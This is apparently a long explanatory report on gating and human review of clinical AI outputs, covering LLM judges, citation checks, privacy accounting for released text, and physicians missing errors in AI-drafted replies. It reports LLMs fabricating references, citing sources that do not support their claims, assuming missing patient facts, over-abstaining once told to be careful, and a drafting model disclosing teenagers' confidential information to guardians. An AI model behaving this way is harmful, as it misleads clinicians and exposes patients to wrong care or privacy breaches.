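| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe (held) | 8 | 45 | 53 |
| Judge: safe (released) | 0 | 67 | 67 |
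| Total | 8 | 112 | 120 |

Only 15% of the held answers were unsafe, so a reviewer would read about seven of them to find each unsafe one, compared with 15 if every answer went to review. The gate would therefore cut the reading per unsafe answer found by more than half, provided that the reviewer stayed equally careful throughout.

The judge flagged 45 of the 112 safe answers, or 40%. If 2% of answers were unsafe, as in the MedVAL example, it would hold all 20 unsafe answers in every 1,000 and about 394 safe ones. One in 21 held answers would be unsafe, compared with one in 12 at the stricter MedVAL gate.

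*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes putting a stronger model between the first screen and the human reviewer to reduce false alarms. Sonnet looks suited to this because it passed 98% of the answers that physicians called safe in a later set, but only one of the answers it graded in that set was unsafe, so its rate of missed errors is unknown. Until someone measures that rate, a hospital could use the second model to move the most worrying answers to the top of the queue, but should not let it remove any.

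GPT-5.4-nano's sensitivity also needed a better test, because 8 out of 8 is weak evidence and Afrasyab had built the earlier sets around the judge's labels. For the new set, Afrasyab chose 72 answers without looking at any judge's label, including many with missing facts or forced commitments. Three physicians could assess 66 of them and rated 6 unsafe by majority vote. The judge flagged all 6, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 61%. It also flagged 27 of the 60 safe answers. If one physician's objection is enough to make an answer unsafe, the judge flagged 7 of 8. Seven of those 8 came from the prompt that forced a commitment, so the test gives hospitals very little evidence about subtler errors under ordinary prompts.

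### A fact missing from the record

The evidence prompt addresses only one kind of weak support, a record that lacks a fact the answer needs. An answer can also cite literature that does not support it, or come from a tool that nobody has tested at the hospital using it. These three problems need different checks.

A missing fact doesn't always matter. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, show how to tell, using clinical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. Let *T* be that threshold, *S*min the total if every missing item is absent, and *S*max the total if every missing item is present:

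- **The conclusion holds whatever the missing facts are if *S*min ≥ *T* or *S*max < *T*.**
- **The missing facts could change it if *S*min < *T* ≤ *S*max.**

An 80-year-old with high blood pressure already scores 2, so a missing diabetes status doesn't affect the category. An 80-year-old with none of the other conditions scores 1 without diabetes and 2 with it, so someone has to find out whether the patient has diabetes.

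Ordinary software can check whether a missing fact could change the conclusion, and this check should probably not be left to an LLM. Watanabe and colleagues gave eight LLMs cases based on scores that the models could explain correctly. With complete information, the models were nearly always right. When a missing fact could change the conclusion, they recognised this in only 11% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they were asked to reason step by step, 102 of the 125 errors came from assuming a plausible value for the missing item. Telling the models to be careful raised the recognition rate to between 43% and 86%, but some then refused cases they could have settled. In a separate test, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that a model abstained in only 13% of the cases in which human annotators thought it should.

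Most clinical answers don't come with a score. For these, a gate can use a fixed list of the information each kind of answer requires and check that each item is present and up to date. The list could include current medicines, allergies and, for certain doses, a recent kidney test. A prescription renewal system that may not access laboratory results would fail this check whenever the dose depends on one.

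When information is missing, the next step may be to ask the patient rather than have a clinician review the case. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same 200 sets of findings, most of them incomplete. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. The models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 sets. Even when given the complete case, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information half the time, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A model's request for information is therefore a poor trigger for review. If a missing fact could change the answer and nobody can obtain it in time, a clinician has to make the decision.

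### A citation that does not support the claim

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

A gate can check whether a cited reference exists by looking it up. This check is still necessary with recent models. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic recommendations were fabricated and that only 49% had every detail right.

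It is harder to check whether a source supports the answer that cites it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that between 50% and 90% of the answers from seven LLMs were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Later models cite better sources, but those sources do not clearly support the answers any better. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* examined answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2026 and found a higher share of high-quality sources in 2026. The share of sources that fully supported the text rose less, and that increase was not statistically significant.

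*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines, with instructions to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best model on this measure, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%. Across all the models, the quotations contradicted only 2 of 7,049 quoted claims. When a quotation fell short, it usually lacked a detail that was in the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start.

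The guideline often contained the missing detail. When an LLM judge searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A gate that held every claim without a sufficient quotation would send 63% of this model's claims to human review. Searching those sections first would reduce that to 15%.

The gate can therefore work in stages. Simple text matching confirms that the quotation is in the source, an LLM judge compares the quotation with the claim, and a search looks for anything still missing. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed closely with two human annotators, though both had co-written the paper. The gate should separately flag strength inflation, which means stating a recommendation more strongly than the source does, for example by turning "should" into "must". It affected about 4% of the quoted claims.

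If the search finds no support for a claim that would change treatment, or if the answer overstates a recommendation, a clinician has to decide. A clinician also has to settle the third question if the answer is about a particular patient, because a guideline can support a claim word for word and still be out of date or written for other patients.

### A tool untested outside the place that built it

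The best-known warning concerns a prediction model, not an LLM. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected by chance. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

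According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one reason for the gap was that Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened. As a result, the model learned to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, where the same measure ranged from 82% to 92%. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours.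 In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version. The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of Epic's models and found that three of the models performed below the range Epic had reported.

To check for this, a gate can use a list of the tools the hospital has tested, with the version, task and patient group for each, and hold every output from a combination that is not on the list. A vendor's update or a new prompt should take a tool off the list until someone tests it again, because the same prompt can affect models very differently. Afrasyab's evidence prompt lowered accuracy by 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 for Gemini. A hospital can collect results safely by running a new tool in the background without showing its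 outputs to clinicians.

Someone then has to decide whether the local results are good enough to end full review, and where to set the threshold. That person can't base these decisions on the tool's own confidence scores, because the scores are as untested as its answers.

### When good care rests on weak evidence

A serious objection is that much good care rests on weak evidence. People with rare diseases or several illnesses often have no large trial to guide their treatment, but their doctors still have to treat them. A gate that held every answer without strong evidence would hold many of the answers clinicians most need. Watanabe and colleagues note that too much abstention can cause harm through unnecessary tests and delayed treatment.

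The objection is correct for some gates. GPT-5.4-nano labeled 64% of the answers to the standard prompt as unsafe, even on diagnostic cases that Afrasyab had left intact. A gate that relied on those labels would hold far too many answers for review.

A gate can check whether an answer describes its evidence accurately, even when that evidence is weak. If the only evidence is a few small studies, "Small studies suggest that this drug may help" can pass, but "this drug works" cannot. A missing fact is a reason to hold an answer only if it could change the conclusion. For a low-risk output, a clear statement of uncertainty may be enough.

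In the remaining answers, the evidence is weak, a mistake could cause serious harm, and reasonable clinicians might disagree. One example is whether a frail patient who often falls should start a blood thinner. None of these studies measured how many such answers would remain, and more software checks would not settle them. For the blood thinner, a clinician has to work with the patient to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding.

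## Privacy risk that builds up across outputs

A clinician can miss aggregate privacy risk as easily as a gate can, because whoever signs the tenth draft about a patient has often not seen the other nine. Organisations that let researchers analyse health records face a similar problem. They keep the records in a secure environment, and trained staff check anything a researcher wants to take out.

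### From request to release

OpenSAFELY, a platform run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, lets researchers analyse NHS patient records without direct access to the raw data. The platform runs code that researchers write and puts the resulting tables and graphs on a secure server. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* then requires researchers to remove every count of 7 or fewer and round the rest to the nearest 5.

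The researcher then fills in a form describing each file and any changes made to protect patients. Two output checkers independently examine the files and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. They might approve a table once the researcher has rounded a column, but they reject any figures for a single GP practice, which the platform never releases. Files leave the platform only when both checkers approve them, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025).

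OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts and about 25% to missing context. Some researchers, for instance, do not explain how a file differs from a version the checkers have already seen. The checkers need to know this because a small difference between two versions can expose a patient.

The checkers are researchers and data scientists, and they do not see the raw records either. Everyone who uses the platform takes a course on handling confidential data. Checkers take a second course on the risks of different kinds of output and what to do when a researcher objects to a rejection. They must then pass an assessment made up of sample requests and an essay question, according to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023). *SACRO*, a page from DARE UK, the British programme that funds work on such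 environments, describes two expert checkers as typical of them.

### What the software can check

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a free toolkit that tests results while the researcher is still working. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The researcher adds the prefix "acro" to an ordinary command for making a table. The software makes the table, checks it against the environment's limits, such as the minimum number of people in each cell, and marks it as a pass, a fail or in need of review. The researcher can remove the risky cells or request an exception, and a human checker decides.

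A pass means only that the output has met a minimum set of tests. People still have to judge the context, because the same number can be harmless in one table and revealing in another. For example, a count of zero for people who were born without an organ and later had cancer of that organ reveals nothing, but a count of zero for people in a region who earn above a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there.

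Smith, Albashir and colleagues report in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland ran SACRO on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The paper gives no figures, and a comparison with human decisions could not show what both SACRO and the human checkers had missed. The version of SACRO that Preen and colleagues describe also does not compare one table with another, because it tests each output when the researcher produces it.

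### A count of 12, then a count of 11

Suppose a diabetes clinic publishes a monthly count of its patients who also have HIV. The count is 12 in March and 11 in April. Both counts pass OpenSAFELY's threshold and the stricter one at HBS (2026), Northern Ireland's service for research on health records, which allows no cell under 10. But if the only change between the two reports was that one patient left the clinic, anyone who knows who left can compare the counts and learn that this person has HIV.

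The same subtraction works on two tables published on the same day. In an example from OpenSAFELY's guidance, one table shows that 8 people aged 21 to 30 have heart disease and another shows that 7 of them are men, so exactly one is a woman.

Rounding to the nearest 5 helps, because 12 and 11 both become 10. OpenSAFELY at first recommended rounding only where checkers saw a risk of this kind. Its *Updated disclosure control guidance* explains that it extended the advice to all counts as the number of projects grew, because checkers could not consider everything already public or anticipate every later release. But rounding can still fail. If the clinic's true counts were 13 and 12, it would publish 15 and 10, and someone who knew that only one patient had left would still learn that patient's diagnosis.

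Removing small counts can also hide less than it seems to. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes a test on 52 hospital stays inside a secure environment in London. The published table gives two ethnic groups only as "<5". The other four groups add up to 47, so the two hidden groups must total exactly 5. That total does not identify anyone, but another table about the same 52 patients might.

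### Putting a limit on the total

Differential privacy limits what a whole series of releases can reveal. The organisation adds random noise to each result, so that including or leaving out any one person changes the chance of any given result only slightly. A number called epsilon (*ε*) sets the limit on that change, and a smaller *ε* means more noise and more privacy. With enough noise, an outsider can learn almost nothing from a difference of one between two monthly counts.

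The limits for separate releases from the same data add up. In the simplest form of accounting:

**total privacy loss ≤ *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ**

If the clinic sets a total privacy budget of 1 and each monthly count uses 0.1, it can publish ten counts. After that it has to stop or openly decide to accept more risk. The mathematics does not determine how large the budget should be. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that they know of no data protection authority that has set a value.

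Adding random noise can protect privacy in statistics, but a hospital can't add it to a patient's dose. For clinical text, the hospital can use only the accounting part of this method, which means keeping a running total of the private information it has revealed and setting a threshold at which a person must review it.

### Models and text are harder to check than tables

A researcher may want to export a trained model from a trusted research environment as well as the results. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) points out that most models are too complex for a checker to inspect by eye, and that seeing nothing disclosive is no reason to conclude that the model is safe.

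Software can attack the model instead. In a membership inference attack, someone gives the model a person's record and guesses from its response whether that record was in the training data. If all the training records came from an HIV clinic, correctly guessing that the record was included reveals the person's diagnosis. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents a companion toolkit, SACRO-ML, that runs such attacks before release. The toolkit also warns researchers before training if their settings are likely to make the model retain details of individual records.

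A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. On 1,000 training records, it would produce about one flag by chance, so a few genuine leaks would not stand out. A better attack may also appear later, and nobody can recall a model once others have copies. If the hospital keeps the model and only answers queries, it can shut the service down but cannot take back answers already given.

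Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, reviews the main attacks and concludes that most seem less effective in the real world than a first reading of the literature suggests. That is a good reason to test a small statistical model less heavily than an LLM trained on clinical notes, but a weaker reason to publish the LLM, because publication can't be undone.

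Written text poses a different problem because it is hard to check. OpenSAFELY now discourages researchers from exporting log files and web-page reports, partly because checkers struggle to separate the results from the surrounding text. An AI-written summary is nearly all prose and has no table cells, so a small-count rule can't be applied to it.

### What a de-identified note still reveals

The usual protection for text is de-identification, which means removing names, addresses and other direct identifiers. In the United States, the Safe Harbor rule lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Software does most of the removal, and its performance varies widely between hospitals and types of note. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes in which dictionary-based tools found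 97%.

Even the test results for de-identification software may be too optimistic, because a tool can miss a name and still get a perfect score if the reference answers missed it too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that LLMs with prompts tailored to an institution recovered identifiers that both the software and the reference answers had missed.

Removing every identifier would not solve the problem either, because a medical history can itself be distinctive. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* mentions rare diagnoses, unique patterns of procedures and specific drug regimens as details that could help re-identify someone.

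*K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how quickly such details add up when a clinician discusses a patient with a chatbot. It measures *k*, the number of people in a population who match everything disclosed so far. When *k* is 1, the description fits only one person. The team took 5,000 patients from a synthetic population of 133,262 and disclosed up to 11 facts about each, roughly in the order a doctor presents a case. The first facts were age by decade, sex and race, and later ones included the main condition and medicine. None of the facts was on the Safe Harbor list.

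After the first fact, a typical patient matched about 13,700 people. After the last, 79.9% of patients matched fewer than five people, and 64.6% were unique. Patients who fell below five typically did so after seven facts, or after four when the rarest came first. An attacker would still need the transcript and a database to match it against. In a population larger than 133,262, more people would fit each description, so *k* would fall more slowly. However, the simulation gave only one main medicine per patient, and real conversations often include several, which could make *k* fall faster.

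That simulation did not use an LLM, but LLMs make the matching step easier. Both Weatherhead and colleagues and Brännvall and colleagues cite work in which LLMs linked text to people or records at scale. It is unclear how often this succeeds with patients' notes. The 2025 review *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* describes the risk that remains after de-identification as difficult to quantify.

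### Rare leaks in thousands of replies

Privacy risk also grows when nobody combines anything. Suppose each AI reply has a small chance *p* of telling someone a secret, and that the replies are independent. The chance of at least one leak in *n* replies is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If each reply has a 0.1% chance (*p*) of leaking private information and a hospital sends 2,000 replies, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%, and the hospital should expect two leaks on average. A reviewer who catches 30% of leaks lowers the chance that at least one gets through to 75%, and one who catches 90% lowers it to 18%.

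Messages from teenagers are one example. American adolescents can consent to some kinds of care on their own and have some privacy rights over the records of that care. Many hospitals give the teenager and the parent separate portal accounts, but parents often use the teenager's. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* covered 3,429 accounts at three institutions and found that guardians had used more than half of the accounts that sent messages.

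Tse, Zahedivash and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Responses to Adolescent Patient and Proxy Messages*, tested whether an LLM could handle this. GPT-4 drafted replies to 300 messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17 at Stanford's children's hospital system. It had access to each patient's problem list, medicines and laboratory results, and pediatricians reviewed its drafts. Parents or other caregivers had written 213 of the messages and adolescents 35, while it was unclear who had written the other 52.

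GPT-4 recognised that a caregiver was writing in 76% of the messages caregivers sent, and missed about 51. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports that two of the 300 drafts disclosed confidential information to a caregiver unprompted. That is 0.67%, although with only two cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.4%. At 0.67%, at least one leak becomes more likely than not after 104 replies, and 2,000 replies would contain about 13 leaks. GPT-4 is now old and current models may do better, but even a rate ten times lower would produce one or two leaks in every 2,000 replies.

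Identifying the sender as a separate step seems to work better. Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024), in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*, gave GPT-4 only that task, and it caught about 98% of the messages that guardians wrote. At that rate it would have missed about 4 of the 213 caregivers. It also wrongly flagged about 11% of the other messages, which does little harm if the only result is a reply without confidential details. A hospital could also give the drafting model only the parts of the record that a parent may see, so that it has no confidential test results to repeat.

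### A log that triggers review

A pediatrician who knows the family could have caught either of those two leaks by reading the draft. But a clinician can't judge accumulated risk from one draft, because that requires knowing what the hospital has already sent, who received it and how many other patients fit the combined description. Weatherhead and colleagues note that clinicians have no tools for assessing this risk as they work.

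A hospital could build one from a log. For each output that goes outside the care team, the log would record the recipient, the patient and any identifying facts. Before each new release, software would count how many patients in the hospital's records match everything the recipient already has. In the following made-up example, a software company receives three de-identified notes under the same patient code.

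| Note | New fact | Patients who match all facts so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | Woman in her 60s | 9,400 |
| Second | Sarcoidosis, an uncommon inflammatory disease | 31 |
| Third | Hip replacement in 2025 | 4 |

The gate would hold the third note if the threshold were 11. Eleven is a reasonable starting point because the US agency that runs Medicare does not allow direct reporting of counts from 1 to 10. The third note may look the most harmless of the three, and a reviewer who saw only that note would have no reason to stop it.

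Counting matches is pointless for replies to patients, because the recipient already knows who the patient is. For these replies, the hospital could instead limit the expected number of leaks, calculated by multiplying the number of replies by the leak rate found in retrospective audits. If the rate is 0.1% and the hospital tolerates one expected leak per quarter, automated release would end after 1,000 replies and a person would review the rest that quarter. Any confirmed leak should also trigger a check of similar replies.

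A hospital would have to test either scheme before relying on it. The log would also need tighter access controls than the notes, because it puts the information an attacker would want in one place.

A privacy specialist is probably the right reviewer for outputs that the log holds. The decision depends on the recipient, earlier releases and the size of the matching group. OpenSAFELY's checkers make similar judgements without seeing raw records. American law already allows an expert in statistical methods to certify that the risk of re-identification is very small, as an alternative to Safe Harbor.

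But the specialist should not edit the medical content alone. Removing the year of the hip replacement might protect the patient but make the note useless, so a clinician should confirm the change. A clinician who knows the confidentiality rules is the better reviewer for a reply to a teenager, where the privacy risk is visible in the draft.

### Slow and inconsistent checking

The main objection to manual checking is that it is slow. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests over 16 months. Checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. They timed 75 reviews, of which about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30, so most of the delay was waiting. Preen and colleagues quote a DARE UK report that describes staffing shortages as a barrier to expanding these environments.

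A patient who asks about a medicine often cannot wait a week for an answer, as researchers usually can for a data table. If a hospital sent 2,000 replies a week and two checkers each spent one minute on every reply, they would need about 67 staff hours a week and would still miss any risk that appears only across several replies. In clinical care, software has to do the counting and send people only the outputs that cross a threshold.

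Organisations also check outputs differently. A count of 9 fails in Northern Ireland, while OpenSAFELY would round it to 10 and release it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides counts below 16 in its cancer statistics. DARE UK cites inconsistent behaviour between environments as one reason for developing SACRO.

Different thresholds may reflect different data. It would be more worrying if checkers working under the same rules often missed unsafe outputs. The published times and rejection figures do not show whether they do. If two checkers each catch 70% of unsafe files and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 91%. But the second checker adds nothing if both miss the same files because neither has seen an earlier table. OpenSAFELY could measure how often this happens by planting pairs of tables that are safe separately but disclose patient information when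 combined.

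## Replies to patients drafted by AI and sent by doctors

Health systems that use AI to draft replies to patients usually require a clinician to send each one, so the errors that reach patients are the ones the clinician misses. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

### From draft to reply

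*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The live pilots ran mainly inside Epic's records software, often with GPT-4 and some customisation by the hospital. The software drafts a reply to each incoming message, and the clinician sees the draft on opening the message. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff at NYU Langone Health in New York could press a "Start with Draft" button, begin a blank reply or use their usual reply screen.

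A clinician who picks the AI draft can edit it or send it unchanged, and even an unchanged draft reaches the patient as a message from their doctor. In California, if a licensed clinician has reviewed the message, the law does not require telling the patient that AI wrote it.

### Four errors among eighteen drafts

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in such drafts, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an error. The physicians could edit each draft or send it unchanged, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained in the replies.

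| Planted error | What the physician needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | The patient's medicine list, or a careful eye |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No response to urgent signs of a possible blood clot | A close reading of the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | A close reading of the message about the child |

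Diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood, can kill a child who is not treated quickly. The draft contained general advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem.

Physicians did little better with the other three errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error or failed to correct it properly, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. That range is so narrow that the type of error seems to have made little difference. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four.

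Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each flawed draft unedited, according to Medical Economics. Since 13 to 15 missed the error in each draft, at least four edited the draft but left the error in. Of the 11 to 13 who edited each draft, only five to seven fixed the error.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy, 80% said they reduced mental workload, 75% considered them safe to use, and 70% considered them accurate. All but one of the physicians had just sent a patient an uncorrected error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

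Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful. The physicians may also have been tired, or found it hard to think of another diagnosis once they had read a plausible one.

A detection rate of about a third is close to the 30% used earlier for a weak reviewer. If 20 in every 1,000 drafts had a serious error, and doctors sent every draft after correcting the errors they noticed, patients would receive about 13 drafts with a serious error.

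That figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate in a real clinic. With only 20 physicians in the study, the share who would spot the ketoacidosis could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The researchers chose the four errors, and a different four might have been easier to spot. The physicians may have been less careful because the patients were fictitious, although people also tend to take more care when they know they are being studied. More than a fifth of the drafts were flawed. Serious errors are probably less common in most inboxes, which may make it harder to stay alert for them. Every physician had a draft for every message, so the study does not show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing from scratch.

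The clot and the ketoacidosis were both apparent from what the patient or parent wrote, so grading incoming messages for urgency could have caught them before the AI drafted a reply.

### Wrong advice in other settings

Radiologists had shown a similar weakness two years earlier, in the mammography experiment with suggestions from a pretend AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also tested moderately experienced readers, whose accuracy fell by 57 percentage points when the suggested rating was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell by 60 points, so moderate experience gave almost no protection.

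Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. They scored 4.0 on the team's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers.

These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, but a doctor checking a drafted reply may have to open the chart to find the evidence. Lack of information can explain some of the errors that doctors miss in these drafts, but the mammography result suggests that giving them the information would not be enough.

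The errors in that experiment were wrong suggestions, but two of the errors in Biro's simulation were missing warnings. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small eye-tracking study that is closer to the case of missing warnings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was there. The test set had far more errors than a screening clinic would see, so the size of the drop may be different in practice.

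The same review describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors may well miss errors in replies drafted by a colleague for the same reason, and a health system that compares AI drafts with perfect human drafts is using the wrong comparison.

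The trial closest to Biro's question is a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* separately reports that the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group whose advice was sound and 76.1% of the time in the group whose advice was wrong on three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points.

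The second average covers three cases with sound advice and three with errors. If those physicians did as well as the others on the sound cases, they were right about 62% of the time on the cases with errors. That is a serious drop in accuracy, but much better than catching one error in three.

The physicians' tasks may explain part of the difference. In Pakistan, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, give the evidence for and against their diagnoses and propose next steps, and the advice was optional. Biro's physicians received a finished reply and only had to decide whether to change it. This explanation is only a guess, because the errors also differed. It would be worth testing whether doctors catch more errors when they decide what to tell the patient before seeing the draft.

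The AI course did not prevent this harm, and there is better evidence for warnings about specific answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of traffic-light signals and accuracy ratings with 72 physicians, all of whom had AI training. Physicians who saw the signals and ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be anything from slight to large.

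Together these experiments make it unlikely that Biro's result was a fluke. But none of them involved replies to patients, so they support the direction of the effect much more than its size.

### Drafts in New York inboxes

The New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), analysed logs of every action 75 healthcare professionals took in patient-record software between October 2023 and August 2024. The period included more than 55,000 patient messages.

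Staff used "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the prompts, and it rose most among physicians. Physicians preferred short, neutral drafts, while support staff were more open to warm ones.

The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. The 19.4% must therefore refer mainly to messages that staff answered, because otherwise almost every reply would have started from a draft. On that reading, about one draft in 26 turned into a reply, and staff had to skim the rest or learn to ignore them.

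When staff used a draft, the median response took 331 seconds, compared with 355 for one written from scratch. That saves 24 seconds, or just under 7%, but NYU Tandon notes that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving. Staff also chose which drafts to use, and may have picked those for simple questions, which would have been quick to answer anyway.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* evaluated AI-drafted replies at a hospital that does not work in English, where clinicians used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Clinicians wrote replies faster when the draft was usable, but they took longer to act after opening a message, so their total inbox time barely changed.

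### How much a doctor would rewrite

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) studied the editing of AI drafts rather than their use. They collected about 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at a rural health system, from January 2020 to September 2024. They had LLMs answer old or partly synthetic messages and compared each draft with a clinician's reply. The health system had not adopted AI drafting, so no patient received these drafts.

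A small LLM trained for the task checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the reply counted as text the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft counted as text to delete. The team combined the two into one score that estimates how much editing the draft would save. The LLM's judgments matched those of human annotators 96% of the time.

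The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing what good replies contain, would have saved an estimated 26% of the editing. A much smaller model, trained on examples of better and worse replies, would have saved an estimated 25%. The commercial models' results rest on less data than the study's size suggests, because the team used about 144,000 of the conversations for training and tested those models on only 100 partly synthetic messages.

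Seegmiller and colleagues then had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages and used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. That saved only 24%. A colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the best AI draft, which suggests that much of the editing reflects how individual doctors like to write and what they think is worth telling a patient. Some clinicians, for instance, thought advice about what to do if symptoms got worse would burden patients.

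Other differences are more worrying. The table shows how often certain content appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from three small models without extra guidance.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | LLMs without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

These models gave explanations and recommendations when a clinician would often have asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

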